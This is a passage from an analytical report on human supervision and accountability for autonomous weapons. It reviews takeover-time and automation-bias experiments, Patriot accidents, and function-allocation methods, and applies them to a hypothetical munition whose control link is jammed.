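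Accident reports are a poor guide to how often a change of autonomy level goes wrong. Patriot crews may have moved launchers from standby to ready many times in 2003 without harming anyone, but investigators had no reason to count these occasions. Near misses are also easy to overlook. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of several during the Gulf War of 1991. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of what air-defence systems imply for the debate on autonomous weapons, illustrates the operator's role with Iran Air 655, the Patriot accidents and the shootdowns of a Malaysian and a Ukrainian airliner. These are good examples of how supervision fails, but they can't show how often it works because it failed in all of them.

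Secrecy is another obstacle. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot and the inquiry reports that Hawley quotes are classified, so outsiders depend on a few summaries and on one researcher who had access. As a result, the crucial fact in the F/A-18 case, that the batteries were in automatic mode, has only one named source.

Inquiries and courts also look for different things. The RAF board wanted to prevent another accident, so it listed every contributing factor and recommended changes. It did not need to decide whether the broad classification criteria mattered more than the missing radio equipment, or whether any person should have corrected either. A prosecutor would have to connect one person's act or omission to the deaths and prove what that person knew. In the F/A-18 case, Central Command said publicly that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status.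 It did not say which soldiers or which procedures, or whether following them would have prevented the launch.

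## What experiments show about operators who supervise and take over

Accident reports rarely show how fast a supervisor could have stepped in, but experiments can measure it. Since the 1990s, researchers have timed people, mostly students and car drivers in simulators, as they take over from automation. Others have measured how much of a decision is still the person's own when a machine gives advice, and some have asked the public whom to blame when a weapon kills the wrong people.

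### Losing track of an automated task

People often struggle to resume a task that a machine has been doing for them, which psychologists call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), an expert system (a program that makes choices from stored rules) helped people with a navigation task and then failed. People took longer to decide what to do after the failure when they had been less aware of the situation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had been watching passively instead of actively processing information.

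Good automation can make it harder for operators to notice a failure in time to take over. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 with a gradually failing engine. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the crew noticed nothing until the autopilot could no longer compensate and the aircraft fell thousands of feet.

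Their own experiment tested ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes as they moved towards the centre of a screen, and there were always too many to catch. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the computer returned full manual control to the student for one minute at three random moments. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked the student what was happening and what would happen next.

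The students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plan themselves and the computer helped carry it out, and fewer when they and the computer worked out the options together. But in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a longer paper on the same kind of task, Endsley and Kaber reported that automating the execution helped only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

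The division of work that produces the best results in routine operation may work poorly when an operator has to take over. This concern applies to terminal guidance on a drone, which automates the execution of the task. Designers can't rely on a medium level of automation to avoid the problem. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes earlier evidence on the effects of different degrees of automation as somewhat mixed.

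### Approving a plan or vetoing it

Engineers call approval, level 5 on the ten-level scale, *management by consent*, and the veto at level 6 *management by exception*. In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared both with manual control. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones looking for targets. One group used software that always gave correct advice, and the other used software that gave wrong advice 5 per cent of the time. The researchers did not tell either group how accurate the advice was.

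Performance was clearly better with approval than with either the veto or manual control. This supports the view that asking for consent keeps people involved without overloading them. But the experiment had only twelve participants, and their ratings of workload, awareness and trust also depended on the other conditions.

Operators who can veto an automated system's actions may rely on it too much. In an experiment that Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell published in 2007, participants supervised several simulated drones with varying amounts of automated help. Those whose software acted unless they objected showed signs of *automation bias*. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines this as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it.

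Approval works as a safeguard only if the operator has time to check each request. Suppose four drones each send an approval request every 30 seconds, and a proper check takes 10 seconds. The operator then has 40 seconds of checking to do every 30 seconds, and must either fall behind or approve some requests without checking them properly. If the operator could only veto attacks, the drones would carry out the unchecked ones. An order that requires human approval is therefore little evidence of good supervision unless it also limits how many weapons one person supervises.

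One way to relieve an overloaded operator is to adjust the level of automation to the workload. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser tested this in 2009 with a simulated reconnaissance mission in which people identified targets from aerial drones, planned routes for ground robots, answered radio messages and watched a map for changes. In one condition, software that recognised targets was always on. In another, it came on only when the operator's detection of map changes fell below a threshold. Both conditions beat manual control, but the adaptive software improved change detection and reduced workload more than the always-on software did.

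This is good evidence that adaptive automation can help operators, but the automation also makes an investigator's job harder. The software comes on when the operator is missing things, so the operator may also miss the change. Nobody orders the change at that moment, although somebody set the threshold beforehand. A log would need to show when the software came on, what triggered it and whether the operator acknowledged the change.

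### How long a takeover takes

There is much more data on drivers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. The experiments measured the time from a request to take over, or from a visible event such as an obstacle, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds.

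The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it shows how long people take when they are not rushed. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments, which isolates the effect of one change better than comparing across experiments.

| Change in the situation | Average effect on takeover time (seconds) |
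|---|---|
| The driver is holding a device | +1.33 |
| The driver has more time before the deadline | +1.35 |
| The driver's eyes were closed beforehand | +1.19 |
| The driver is doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 |
| The car requests a takeover, instead of leaving the driver to notice the event | −0.58 |
| The request uses sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 |
| The driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 |
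| The driver is taking over for the second time | −1.00 |

The figures for closed eyes, sound or vibration, and anticipation each come from five or fewer experiments. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Martens and Zhang (2020) added in a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that participants knew they were in an experiment and that the analysis covered how quickly people took over, not how well.

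Sekadakis and Yannis reviewed 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* and found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration, more wandering within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. They also found that urgent requests were associated with takeover times 36.7 per cent longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster in urgent situations. The two analyses may have defined urgency differently. Until someone explains the difference, opposing expert witnesses could each cite a meta-analysis to support their position.

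Averages are also a poor basis for deciding how much time people need. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) review 100 articles and stress that takeover times are usually skewed, because some people need far longer than the average. Suppose that operators take four seconds on average to abort an attack, with a standard deviation of two seconds and a skewed (log-normal) distribution. If they had five seconds to act, nearly a quarter of them would be too late.

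The munition's operator would have had about five seconds if the radio link had lasted until 4:45. A driver who hears an alarm knows that something is wrong and that they will probably need to brake or steer. The operator would get no alarm if the software mistook the second vehicle for a valid target, and would first have to notice that it was not the marked truck. The 2.72-second average therefore probably understates how long the operator would need.

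Warnings can also come too late to help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars and found that, when their steering could not handle a situation, the cars asked the driver to take over about half a second before leaving the lane. Hardly any driver could respond in that time.

### Relying on advice about friend and enemy

A supervisor with enough time may still accept a wrong answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

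After five practice rounds, participants judged ten images of partly or completely obscured aircraft and had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The recommendation was correct or incorrect at random.

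People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. Random advice on a choice between two answers contradicts a person about half the time, so if everyone who switched did so to follow the advice, people followed it in nearly half of the disagreements. But they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, hardly better than guessing. Many therefore had good reason to want help, and a switch does not by itself prove bias.

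The main finding was that people's background in AI predicted how often they changed their answer on the AI's advice. The measure of background combined experience, familiarity and knowledge. Those with the least background changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, while people who know more understand its limits. The evidence for the top of the scale is thin because only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions completely correctly.

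The experiment compared people who already differed and did not train anyone, so it doesn't show that a short course on AI would make operators more trusting. Its results are still a reason to test operators' behaviour after a course, and not only their knowledge.

In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues reported a stronger result from two experiments on simulated decisions to kill. Participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases and performed substantially worse as a result. Again, the participants were not soldiers and nobody could die, but they made the error that matters at 4:40.

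### How much of the decision is the person's own?

People can also trust a machine too little. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured how much people contribute to decisions that a machine helps them make. Their measure of "responsibility" is causal. It captures how much of a person's choice the machine's signal does not already determine, and it doesn't establish legal blame.

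In their first experiment, sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors. They had to accept short rectangles as intact and reject long ones as defective, although the two groups overlapped in length. A red or green signal showed how a computer had classified each rectangle. For half of the students, the researchers made the lengths hard to tell apart. Every student judged 100 items with a weak aid, which classified 69 per cent of items correctly, and 100 with an accurate one, which classified 87 per cent correctly.

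Douer and Meyer's model predicted what a perfectly rational person would contribute in each situation, and they compared this with what the students did.

| Student's own ability | Computer's accuracy | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The prediction failed most clearly for weak students with an accurate aid. They relied on their own judgement much more than they should have, and would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the aid's signal. The student and the aid together scored 2.0 on the ability to tell the two kinds of item apart, while the aid alone scored 2.3.

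This seems to contradict the experiments on automation bias, but in both cases people adjusted too little to the quality of the advice. Douer and Meyer's weak students relied more on the accurate aid than on the weak one, but by much less than was optimal. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, describing the AI as extensively tested instead of unfinished raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points. Matthew Miller thinks commanders should know a weapon's error rate, but telling operators that rate may therefore change their behaviour less than a lawyer would expect.

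Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human in the loop does not ensure that the human contributes anything meaningful. If a machine is much better at recognising targets than its operator, the operator may formally decide every attack but have little influence on the outcome. Their results are also a reason not to increase the human share for its own sake, since the weak students contributed more than predicted and the extra contribution consisted largely of mistakes.

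The experiment's conditions favoured careful thought. Students could look at each rectangle for up to 30 seconds, learned after each item whether they were right, and lost at most two points for an error. Defects made up 40 per cent of the items, whereas a crew may wait weeks for a real target. However, the task was simple enough to measure the person's contribution, which is much harder to do for an officer in a crowded command post.

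### Feeling responsible

Douer and Meyer also asked participants to rate their own contribution, and these ratings correlated strongly with the model's predictions. People apparently notice, at least roughly, when a machine is making most of the decisions.

Other researchers indirectly measure the *sense of agency*, the feeling of causing something by one's own action. When people press a key by choice and a tone follows, they tend to judge the interval between the two as shorter than it was. Many psychologists treat a weaker illusion as a sign of a weaker sense of agency. In 2012 Bruno Berberian and colleagues used this measure with people supervising a simulated aircraft under different autopilot settings. As automation increased, the illusion weakened and participants rated their control lower.

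Orders have a similar effect. In experiments that Emilie Caspar and colleagues published in 2016, participants could harm another person for a small payment, either by choice or on the experimenter's orders. Under orders, they judged the interval between their action and its result to be longer, which suggests that they had a weaker sense of having caused the result. A soldier who approves a machine's recommendation under a commander's standing order is subject to both influences, though these experiments did not test them together.

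Feeling less responsible is no defence in court, and someone can feel guilty about an accident that nobody could have prevented. But an operator who regards a strike as the software's decision may check the picture less carefully beforehand. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiments measure how responsible operators feel, not how carefully they check.

### Whom the public blames

Researchers have also tested Sparrow's claim about responsibility by surveying people about whom they would hold responsible. In 2015 the political scientist James Igoe Walsh published a survey experiment on autonomous weapons and bad outcomes such as civilian deaths. People still held political and military leaders responsible when the weapons were autonomous, but they also assigned some of the responsibility to designers and programmers.

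In a study published in 2024, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen presented participants in the United States, Japan and Germany with Sparrow's example of a weapon that commits a war crime. Many were willing to hold the machine itself morally responsible, which Sparrow thinks is impossible, and they partly excused the people who worked with it. Participants also wanted somebody punished, a wish that makes Sparrow's problem so troubling.

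These answers are not evidence about who *is* responsible. Participants read a short story in which the facts are clear, while investigators usually have to argue over the facts. The surveys bear on Elish's prediction that blame falls on the nearest operator. When people were told that a machine had made the choice, they were somewhat more lenient towards the humans, as the inquiries into the Patriot accidents eventually were. People who read only that "the operator failed to intervene" in a news report might answer differently.

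### A veto that nobody can use in time

Blaming an operator for failing to intervene requires that the operator could have intervened. An operator who has the authority to abort and a working radio link, but only two seconds to act, has that option only in theory. Takeover experiments provide numbers for judging such cases. If most trained people with the same display would have needed more time than the operator had, the power to intervene is a weak reason to blame that operator.

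An operator should be compared with people in the same job rather than with the fastest of them. *Highly automated driving*, a study of individual abilities, found that working memory mainly determined whether drivers took over successfully. An armed force can select operators for such abilities, but a court can hardly blame an operator for lacking them if the force put that person at the controls.

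Operators may still be at fault for something they did earlier. An operator who was holding a phone when the alarm sounded may have lost more than a second, and the fault then lies in the choice to pick up the phone. Gradual loss of attention on a long, quiet watch is different, since Kaber and Endsley describe it as a common result of prolonged monitoring. Whoever set the length of the watch had more influence over that loss of attention than the operator did.

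Defenders of human supervision can reply that takeover times can be shortened. Drivers responded one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and 1.41 seconds faster to sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone. Kahn and colleagues argue that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures. An armed force that makes these changes can fairly expect more from its operators, while one that knows about them but still gives its crews only a warning light bears some of the blame.

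Practice and earlier warnings help people take over, but only up to a point. People do better on a second takeover when they repeat the task in the same experiment, often on the same day, which is weak evidence of how a crew that last trained three months ago would perform. Liang and colleagues found that results improve when people have more time than they need, but get worse when the warning comes unnecessarily early. Drivers can then take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

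The munition's software may not recognise its own mistake, so the best trigger for an alarm would be any break in tracking. If the truck disappeared from the camera image at 4:40, the operator's screen could sound an alarm and show the marked truck beside the new target. The operator might then need only a glance to see the difference, though none of this would help if the link had been cut at 4:20.

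### Students, drivers and soldiers

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice, and that there is no reason to expect the public to do this differently. That is plausible for a first impression of an unfamiliar image. It is less convincing for operators who have spent months learning what enemy aircraft look like, or who were trained to trust the system, as the Army's Patriot crews were.

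Real vehicles also give different results from simulators. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, with a mean time of about 1.1 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. The drivers may have been more alert because the danger was real, or better trained. If either is true, soldiers might sometimes react faster than students. But neither simulators nor road tests reproduce combat, where fear, noise and exhaustion could slow soldiers down.

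Fewer experiments compare military personnel with each other, although students would be a poor substitute for them. In 2020 Caspar and colleagues repeated their work on following orders with cadets, officers and privates, who could earn money by giving another person painful shocks. Working in a strict hierarchy seemed to weaken participants' sense of agency whether they were following orders or choosing freely. Trained officers, however, showed a stronger sense of agency. The study compared existing groups, so this difference may come from who becomes an officer, but the result gives some support to the idea that armed forces can train people to feel responsible for their actions.

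The largest difference between these experiments and military operations may be how often the automation fails. The students in Kaber and Endsley's experiment lost the automation three times in ten minutes, so they soon learned to expect it. A crew whose system has worked for months will probably take longer to notice a failure and even longer to believe it has happened.

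## Models of who does what and when control passes

How fast an operator can take over depends partly on what he or she was doing beforehand. Designers largely decide that through *function allocation*, the division of a task's functions between people and machines. Aviation researchers have developed ways to compare these divisions before anyone builds the equipment. Canellas and Haga (2015) applied these methods to weapons in *Toward meaningful human control of autonomous weapons systems through function allocation* and returned to the subject the following year.

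They thought the Geneva talks had stalled because delegates lacked a technical language. The lawfulness of an attack depends on how the person and the weapon divide the work, but delegates discussed autonomy as a property of the weapon and meaningful human control as a property of the person. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* likewise treats the debate on meaningful human control as a debate about allocating roles.

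### Listing functions and finding mismatches

An analyst lists the functions in a task, then notes who has the authority to perform each one and who is responsible for its outcome. The analyst then looks for any *authority-responsibility mismatch*, where one party performs a function and another must answer for the outcome.

Canellas and Haga use the example of the modern airliner, in which the autopilot and related systems control much of the flight path but the crew remains responsible for the safety of the flight. Under US rules, this applies even to a remote pilot. Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer whose research Canellas and Haga build on, said at a 2026 conference that people can delegate authority to the automation and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome (Aerospace America, *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*,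 2026).

Commanders answer for their subordinates' work every day, so a mismatch between authority and responsibility is not necessarily a design error. But it gives extra work to the responsible party, who has to find out what the other is doing and may have to intervene. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015) modelled this work in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*. They simulated three airliners approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller, and sorted the work into eight groups of functions, such as speed control. They defined five ways of dividing authority between the crews and the controller and five ways of dividing responsibility, then ran all 25 combinations. Whenever one side performed an action for which the other had to answer, the program gave the responsible side a monitoring task.

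The total demands on each party depended more on what it was responsible for than on what it did. Dividing the work evenly also increased the information that the crews and the controller needed from each other. In one run, the controller was especially busy from 350 to 480 seconds after the start, and a burst of monitoring began just as that period ended.

The program created the monitoring tasks by rule, so the simulation could not have shown that mismatches are harmless. The simulated crews also acted instantly and made no mistakes. The simulation is useful because it shows when the extra work arrives and whether the person who has to do it is already busy.

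Canellas and Haga used the list of functions to compare two definitions of meaningful human control, one from Article 36 and the other from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which also wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Article 36 required a "positive action" by a human to start an attack, while the committee required "active cognitive participation", and it is hard to tell from the wording whether they disagree. Canellas and Haga then compared both definitions with the three categories in the US directive of 2012. They concluded that either definition, if it became law, would prohibit all three categories, because both assign the function of engaging targets to a human, whereas the directive assigns it to the weapon.

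That result depends on treating "engaging" as one function. If the list separates ordering an attack from steering the weapon to its target, a semi-autonomous missile that an operator launches at a chosen tank could satisfy Article 36. The comparison still supports their case for precise lists, because the definitions leave this choice unstated even though it decides which weapons are legal.

The method also has a problem that did not arise in the Schiphol study, because crews and controllers are people and either can answer for a function. Software cannot answer for one, so every function it performs is a mismatch, and the number of mismatches only measures how much the software does. A more useful test is whether the responsible person can still do the monitoring that a mismatch requires, as the munition's operator can until 4:20.

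A hypothetical allocation for the munition shows another problem. It assumes that the munition holds its course for the five seconds before it switches to autonomous operation.

| Function | 4:00–4:20 | 4:20–4:25 | 4:25–4:40 | 4:40–4:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Operator | Operator's choice stands | Operator's choice stands | Software |
| Recognising the target | Operator | Nobody | Software | Software |
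| Steering | Operator | Nobody | Software | Software |
| Watching for civilians | Operator | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Calling off the attack | Operator | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

After 4:20, no person or machine performs the last two functions. A search for mismatches would miss this gap, because a mismatch can occur only in a function that someone or something is performing. The two functions appear in the table only because the list includes what the law of war requires as well as what the equipment does. Such gaps are typical of *leftover allocation*, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, who cannot do it once the link is down.

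### Models that follow changes over time

Many studies of function allocation compare fixed divisions of work. *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson's report to NASA on research from 2006 to 2010, compares four such divisions between a pilot and the automation during an aircraft's approach. The scenarios included a late descent, unexpected changes of route and a tailwind. Despite its title, the report leaves modelling dynamic allocation, in which the division of work changes, to future research.

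*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) treats switching into and out of automation as a separate design question. It also mentions the alternative of never fully automating any task, so that the person stays aware of the whole operation. That may suit a car or a control room, but it would fail in a remotely operated weapon if the control link were jammed.

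In 2012 Frank Flemisch and colleagues used examples from cars to propose a way to check whether the division of ability, authority, control and responsibility between the partners in a human-machine team makes sense as it changes. Ability makes control possible and authority permits it. A good design keeps all four consistent, so that nobody has to answer for something they had no means of controlling. The researchers identified transitions as a key challenge, including those that begin when one partner's ability changes, as when a driver falls asleep.

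At 4:20, jamming removes the operator's ability to control the munition. In a consistent design, authority and responsibility would pass to someone or something else at that moment. Here, authority to steer passes to the software five seconds later, and no rule determines whether the operator's responsibility has ended.

Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues in the Netherlands describe such changes with *team design patterns*, reusable sketches of how people and machines share a task. A series of sketches can show who does the work at each stage, who supervises and how the arrangement changes. In a 2023 paper on military teams, they treated meaningful human control as something several people exercise over a long period, partly in advance and partly in real time. A sketch of the munition at 4:25 would contain no people, but a series that began before launch would include the commander writing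 the order and the engineer setting the threshold.

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, extend the analysis to a system's whole life. They work at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of Britain's Ministry of Defence, though their paper does not represent the ministry's policy. They draw on a NATO research group whose members included van Diggelen, Flemisch and Devitt, and they start from six dimensions of human control:

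- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action;
- the ability to change the system's behaviour;
- enough time to do so;
- an understanding of the situation;
- an understanding of the system;
- the ability to predict what the system will do.

Each dimension is a matter of degree. A person can change a system's behaviour beforehand by setting limits, and Boardman and McNeish accept that this may be the only feasible form of control when an enemy blocks communications. Planners then have to allow for the moral and legal problems that might arise while nobody can reach the system. The munition's commander could therefore have had considerable control before launch, but only by considering what should happen if the truck disappeared.

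The paper also turns the dimensions into sample requirements for engineers. One is that a system must give trained people the information they need to understand the situation it is likely to face when it acts without supervision. For the munition, this might include a forecast of traffic on the road.

Other requirements contain blanks, such as "[sufficient time]", for each project to fill with a measurable value. These blanks postpone the hardest decisions, much as the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels" of judgement does. But testers cannot run an acceptance test until someone enters a number, and that number can later be evidence of what the armed force thought its operators needed.

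### A transition table for the munition

The table below combines the list of functions with the conditions a person needs to exercise control. Like the munition case, it is an invented illustration and does not come from any of the works named here. Each row is a mode or a change of mode, and "unassigned" marks a point that neither the commander's order nor the munition's design settles.

| Mode or change | Trigger | Who may authorise it | Who performs the functions | What the human knows | Time left to intervene | Who answers | Record kept |
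|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control, 0:00–4:20 | Launch | Commander | Operator chooses the target and steers | What the live video shows | Until impact, if the link holds | Operator for the target, commander for the launch | Video and commands, at the ground station |
| Link lost, 4:20 | Jamming | Nobody, since the enemy causes it | Nobody | That the link is down | None | **Unassigned** | Time of the loss, at the ground station |
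| Switch to autonomous pursuit, 4:25 | Five seconds without a signal | Commander, before launch | Software steers towards the operator's target | The plan, but not whether the switch has happened | None | Commander, but **unassigned** after a change of shift | On board only |
| New target, 4:40 | Software loses the truck and finds another match | **Unassigned** | Software chooses the target and steers | Nothing | None | **Unassigned** | On board only |
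| Link returns before impact | Jamming stops | **Unassigned** | **Unassigned** | What a new image shows, perhaps the wrong vehicle | Seconds | **Unassigned** | Video, at the ground station |

The empty cell at 4:20 spans only five seconds, but the munition, flying at 40 metres a second, travels 200 metres in that time. The engineer presumably chose the delay so that a brief loss of signal would not trigger autonomous pursuit. If the munition flew into a house during those seconds, the commander could say the order covered only what came afterwards.

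At 4:40 nobody may authorise a new target and nobody answers for one. The designers could remove this row by making the munition break off its attack when it loses the truck, or a commander could permit substitute targets and answer for that permission. Naming someone who answers while leaving the authorisation blank would be worse, because that person would answer for a choice nobody had permission to make. The operator's name does not belong in either cell, since the row shows that the operator knew nothing and had no time.

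The situation in the last row did not occur in the munition case, so an accident inquiry might never have considered it. If the link returned at 4:45, the operator would see the second vehicle five seconds before impact. The designers would have to decide whether moving the joystick restores manual control or the software must release it first. Until someone also decides when responsibility returns to the operator, an inquiry could blame the operator for hesitating during those five seconds. British road law avoids this problem for cars by leaving the company responsible until a set period has passed.

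Some weapons need several versions of the same row. For example, the operator of C-RAM, a land-based system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, can choose to have a human in, on or out of the loop. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* argues that humans really make C-RAM's targeting decisions, because the software applies the judgement of the engineers who wrote it.

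If that is right, "software" is only part of the answer to who chose the second vehicle. The table could include an earlier row for setting the recognition threshold, listing the engineer who set it and a named official who approved it. The engineer judged what trucks look like in general and never saw this vehicle, so a separate row would record that judgement without treating it as a decision to attack.

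### Checking the table before anyone relies on it

Three variables distinguish the munition's states in the Pentagon's state transition matrix. Each has two values, so there are eight combinations, and the munition in this case passes through four of them. A fifth could arise if the link returned after 4:40 and the operator took over without marking a new target. The munition would then be under remote control with a target that the software chose.

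A *model checker*, a program that explores every state a design allows, can find such combinations. Engineers give it a rule, such as "if the link and the target are both lost, break off within two seconds", and it searches for a sequence of events that violates the rule. It can also look for any reachable state in which nobody answers for the choice of target.

In 2002 the computer scientist John Rushby used this technique to compare a model of the MD-88 airliner's autopilot with a simple model of what pilots believed about it. The checker found a sequence in which the aircraft would climb past the altitude at which the pilots expected it to level off. With the same comparison, the Army might have learned that an order to make Patriot launchers ready could act as an order to fire. But a model checker examines only the model, so it cannot determine how often a camera will mistake one vehicle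 for another.

Simulation can add traffic, smoke and jamming. Andreas Tolk, in the collection by Williams and Scharre, recommends testing autonomous systems in simulated missions before deployment, and notes that the simulated and physical systems may use the same algorithms. Testers would need 299 independent runs without an unauthorised target being chosen to be 95 per cent confident that the munition chooses one in fewer than 1 per cent of such flights, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the simulation.

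*Measuring human-automation function allocation* proposes measures that researchers can take from computer models, simulations with human participants or real operations. The measures cover eight issues, including workload, mismatches, interruptions and the limits within which the automation works. Using the same measures at each stage would show whether the model had predicted what happened to real crews. As of 2016, Canellas and Haga knew of no computer simulation of how people and autonomous weapons interact.

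Only trials with operators can fill the columns on knowledge and time. Testers could restore the link five seconds before impact and count how many trained operators abort. They could also stop the exercise at random moments and ask operators who is steering, who chose the target and whether they can still call off the attack. If many operators answer wrongly, the table describes the design but not how operators understand the situation.

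Trials should include the commander too, because most of the decisions a person could still affect were made before launch. Devitt observes that simulation research has mostly studied attention and action in real time, so it is less useful here. Her slow rehearsals for commanders could also serve as trials if testers recorded which situations the resulting order failed to cover.

### Records, reviews and orders

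Walker-Munro and Assaad warn that two-way communication between a person and a machine makes it hard to establish which of them made a decision. A log should therefore show what the machine presented to the person as well as what the person ordered. At each change of mode or target, the system would need to record:

- the time and the trigger;
- who or what performed each function before and after;
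- the order that permitted the change, and the commander on duty;
- what the operator's screen showed, and whether the operator acknowledged it;
- the software version, the recognition threshold and the match scores of the old and new targets.

The strike would destroy only part of this record. The ground station can store the order, software version, threshold and duty roster before launch, and the video up to 4:20. Investigators could run the same software on similar scenes, which might show whether it tends to identify such vehicles as the truck. They would still lack images from the final seconds, unless another drone had filmed the road.

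Boardman and McNeish include a framework in which recording who is responsible for an AI system's effects is one of the tasks during deployment. In Williams and Scharre's collection, Tom Keeley proposes a process for auditing and tracing a system's algorithms. He has a commercial interest in the idea because he runs a company whose technology lets devices make judgements. But the process addresses a gap that the munition's match scores would only partly fill, since a score shows how closely an object matched the description but not why it matched.

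The legal review of a new weapon is a natural time to require the table. Reviewers could ask for test evidence on every row and refuse approval while any cell is empty. A software update that added a row, or changed who performs a function, would then trigger another review. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* considers certification by humans as an alternative to control by humans, and such a table would specify what the certifiers were approving.

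But a reviewer cannot know who will be on duty, so the reviewed table would list roles, and the order for each mission would add names, times and places. Devitt's advance control directive would be a suitable place to record these details, and even Wood should not object to recording who decided to deploy the weapon. If the directive covered changes of shift, the "who answers" cell at 4:25 would contain a name whichever commander was on duty.

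### Unlisted states, changing software and unfair tables

No list of states will cover everything that happens in combat. The link could fail intermittently, a second unit could mark the same truck, or the truck's driver could climb out with raised hands. After 4:20 the munition has no pilot to deal with such events. Even civil aviation, which is far more orderly, depends on people to handle irregularities. Pritchett said that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20 per cent of normal commercial flights and that pilots usually resolve them quietly.

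A last row for "any other state" would help. For the munition, that row could have the software break off the attack and make the commander answerable for having launched a weapon with that default. This works only if the software can detect that it is in an unlisted state, and Pritchett criticises most current autonomy for being unable to recognise its own limits and request help. The same default could also be disastrous for an air-defence battery, which would stop firing whenever something unexpected happened.

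The number of combined states also grows quickly as munitions are added. Ten munitions with eight states each have 8¹⁰ combinations, more than a billion. Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control each system separately and still lose control of several working together. Engineers can limit the combinations by preventing the munitions from exchanging targets, though this removes some of the advantage of using them as a group.

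If the software continues to learn, its entry in the table may stay the same while its behaviour changes. After an update, it may still be listed as recognising the target, although it now accepts vehicles that it rejected during the trials. Puscas points out that operators of such systems need additional training to keep their understanding accurate. Boardman and McNeish expect armed forces to reassess human control quickly in the field as circumstances change, and acknowledge that this will be hard. A simple precaution is to freeze the software before each mission and tie the table to that version, but this would not help if the software's value lay in learning during the flight.

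The lawyer Rebecca Crootof has argued that separate dimensions of autonomy may be useful to researchers but are unnecessarily precise for a legal document. This is a persuasive objection to putting the munition's table in a treaty, because the table would be out of date before states had ratified the treaty. But a treaty could require armed forces to keep such tables without prescribing their contents. A court would still have to decide whether the person named in a cell was legally liable.

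Function allocation is also less mature than its tables suggest. *Function Allocation* (2025) reviews methods for nuclear plants in search of techniques that suit modern technology and give designers more than descriptions of who does what. Nuclear engineers have stable plants and trained operators, and they don't face an enemy trying to exploit gaps in the allocation.

The most serious objection is that a complete table can still be unfair. A headquarters could enter under "who answers" the most junior officer available, who might be in no position to refuse. Boardman and McNeish call this arrangement *nominal human control*, in which people are present mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb blame. Flemisch's requirement of consistency offers some protection. If the officer had no say in the authorisation, did not know the error rate and could not stop the launch, the other cells in the row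 would show that the officer should not have been named.

Even a consistent table may allocate functions in a way that nobody should accept. Canellas and Haga say their requirements for a good allocation concern performance rather than ethics. Each party must be able to perform its functions, separately and together, with a reasonable amount of teamwork. A team in which software chose every target could meet these requirements if it performed well enough. Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would object to the munition however complete its table was, because the "time left to intervene" column would still contain "none" from 4:20 onwards.

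## Measures of each party's share in an outcome

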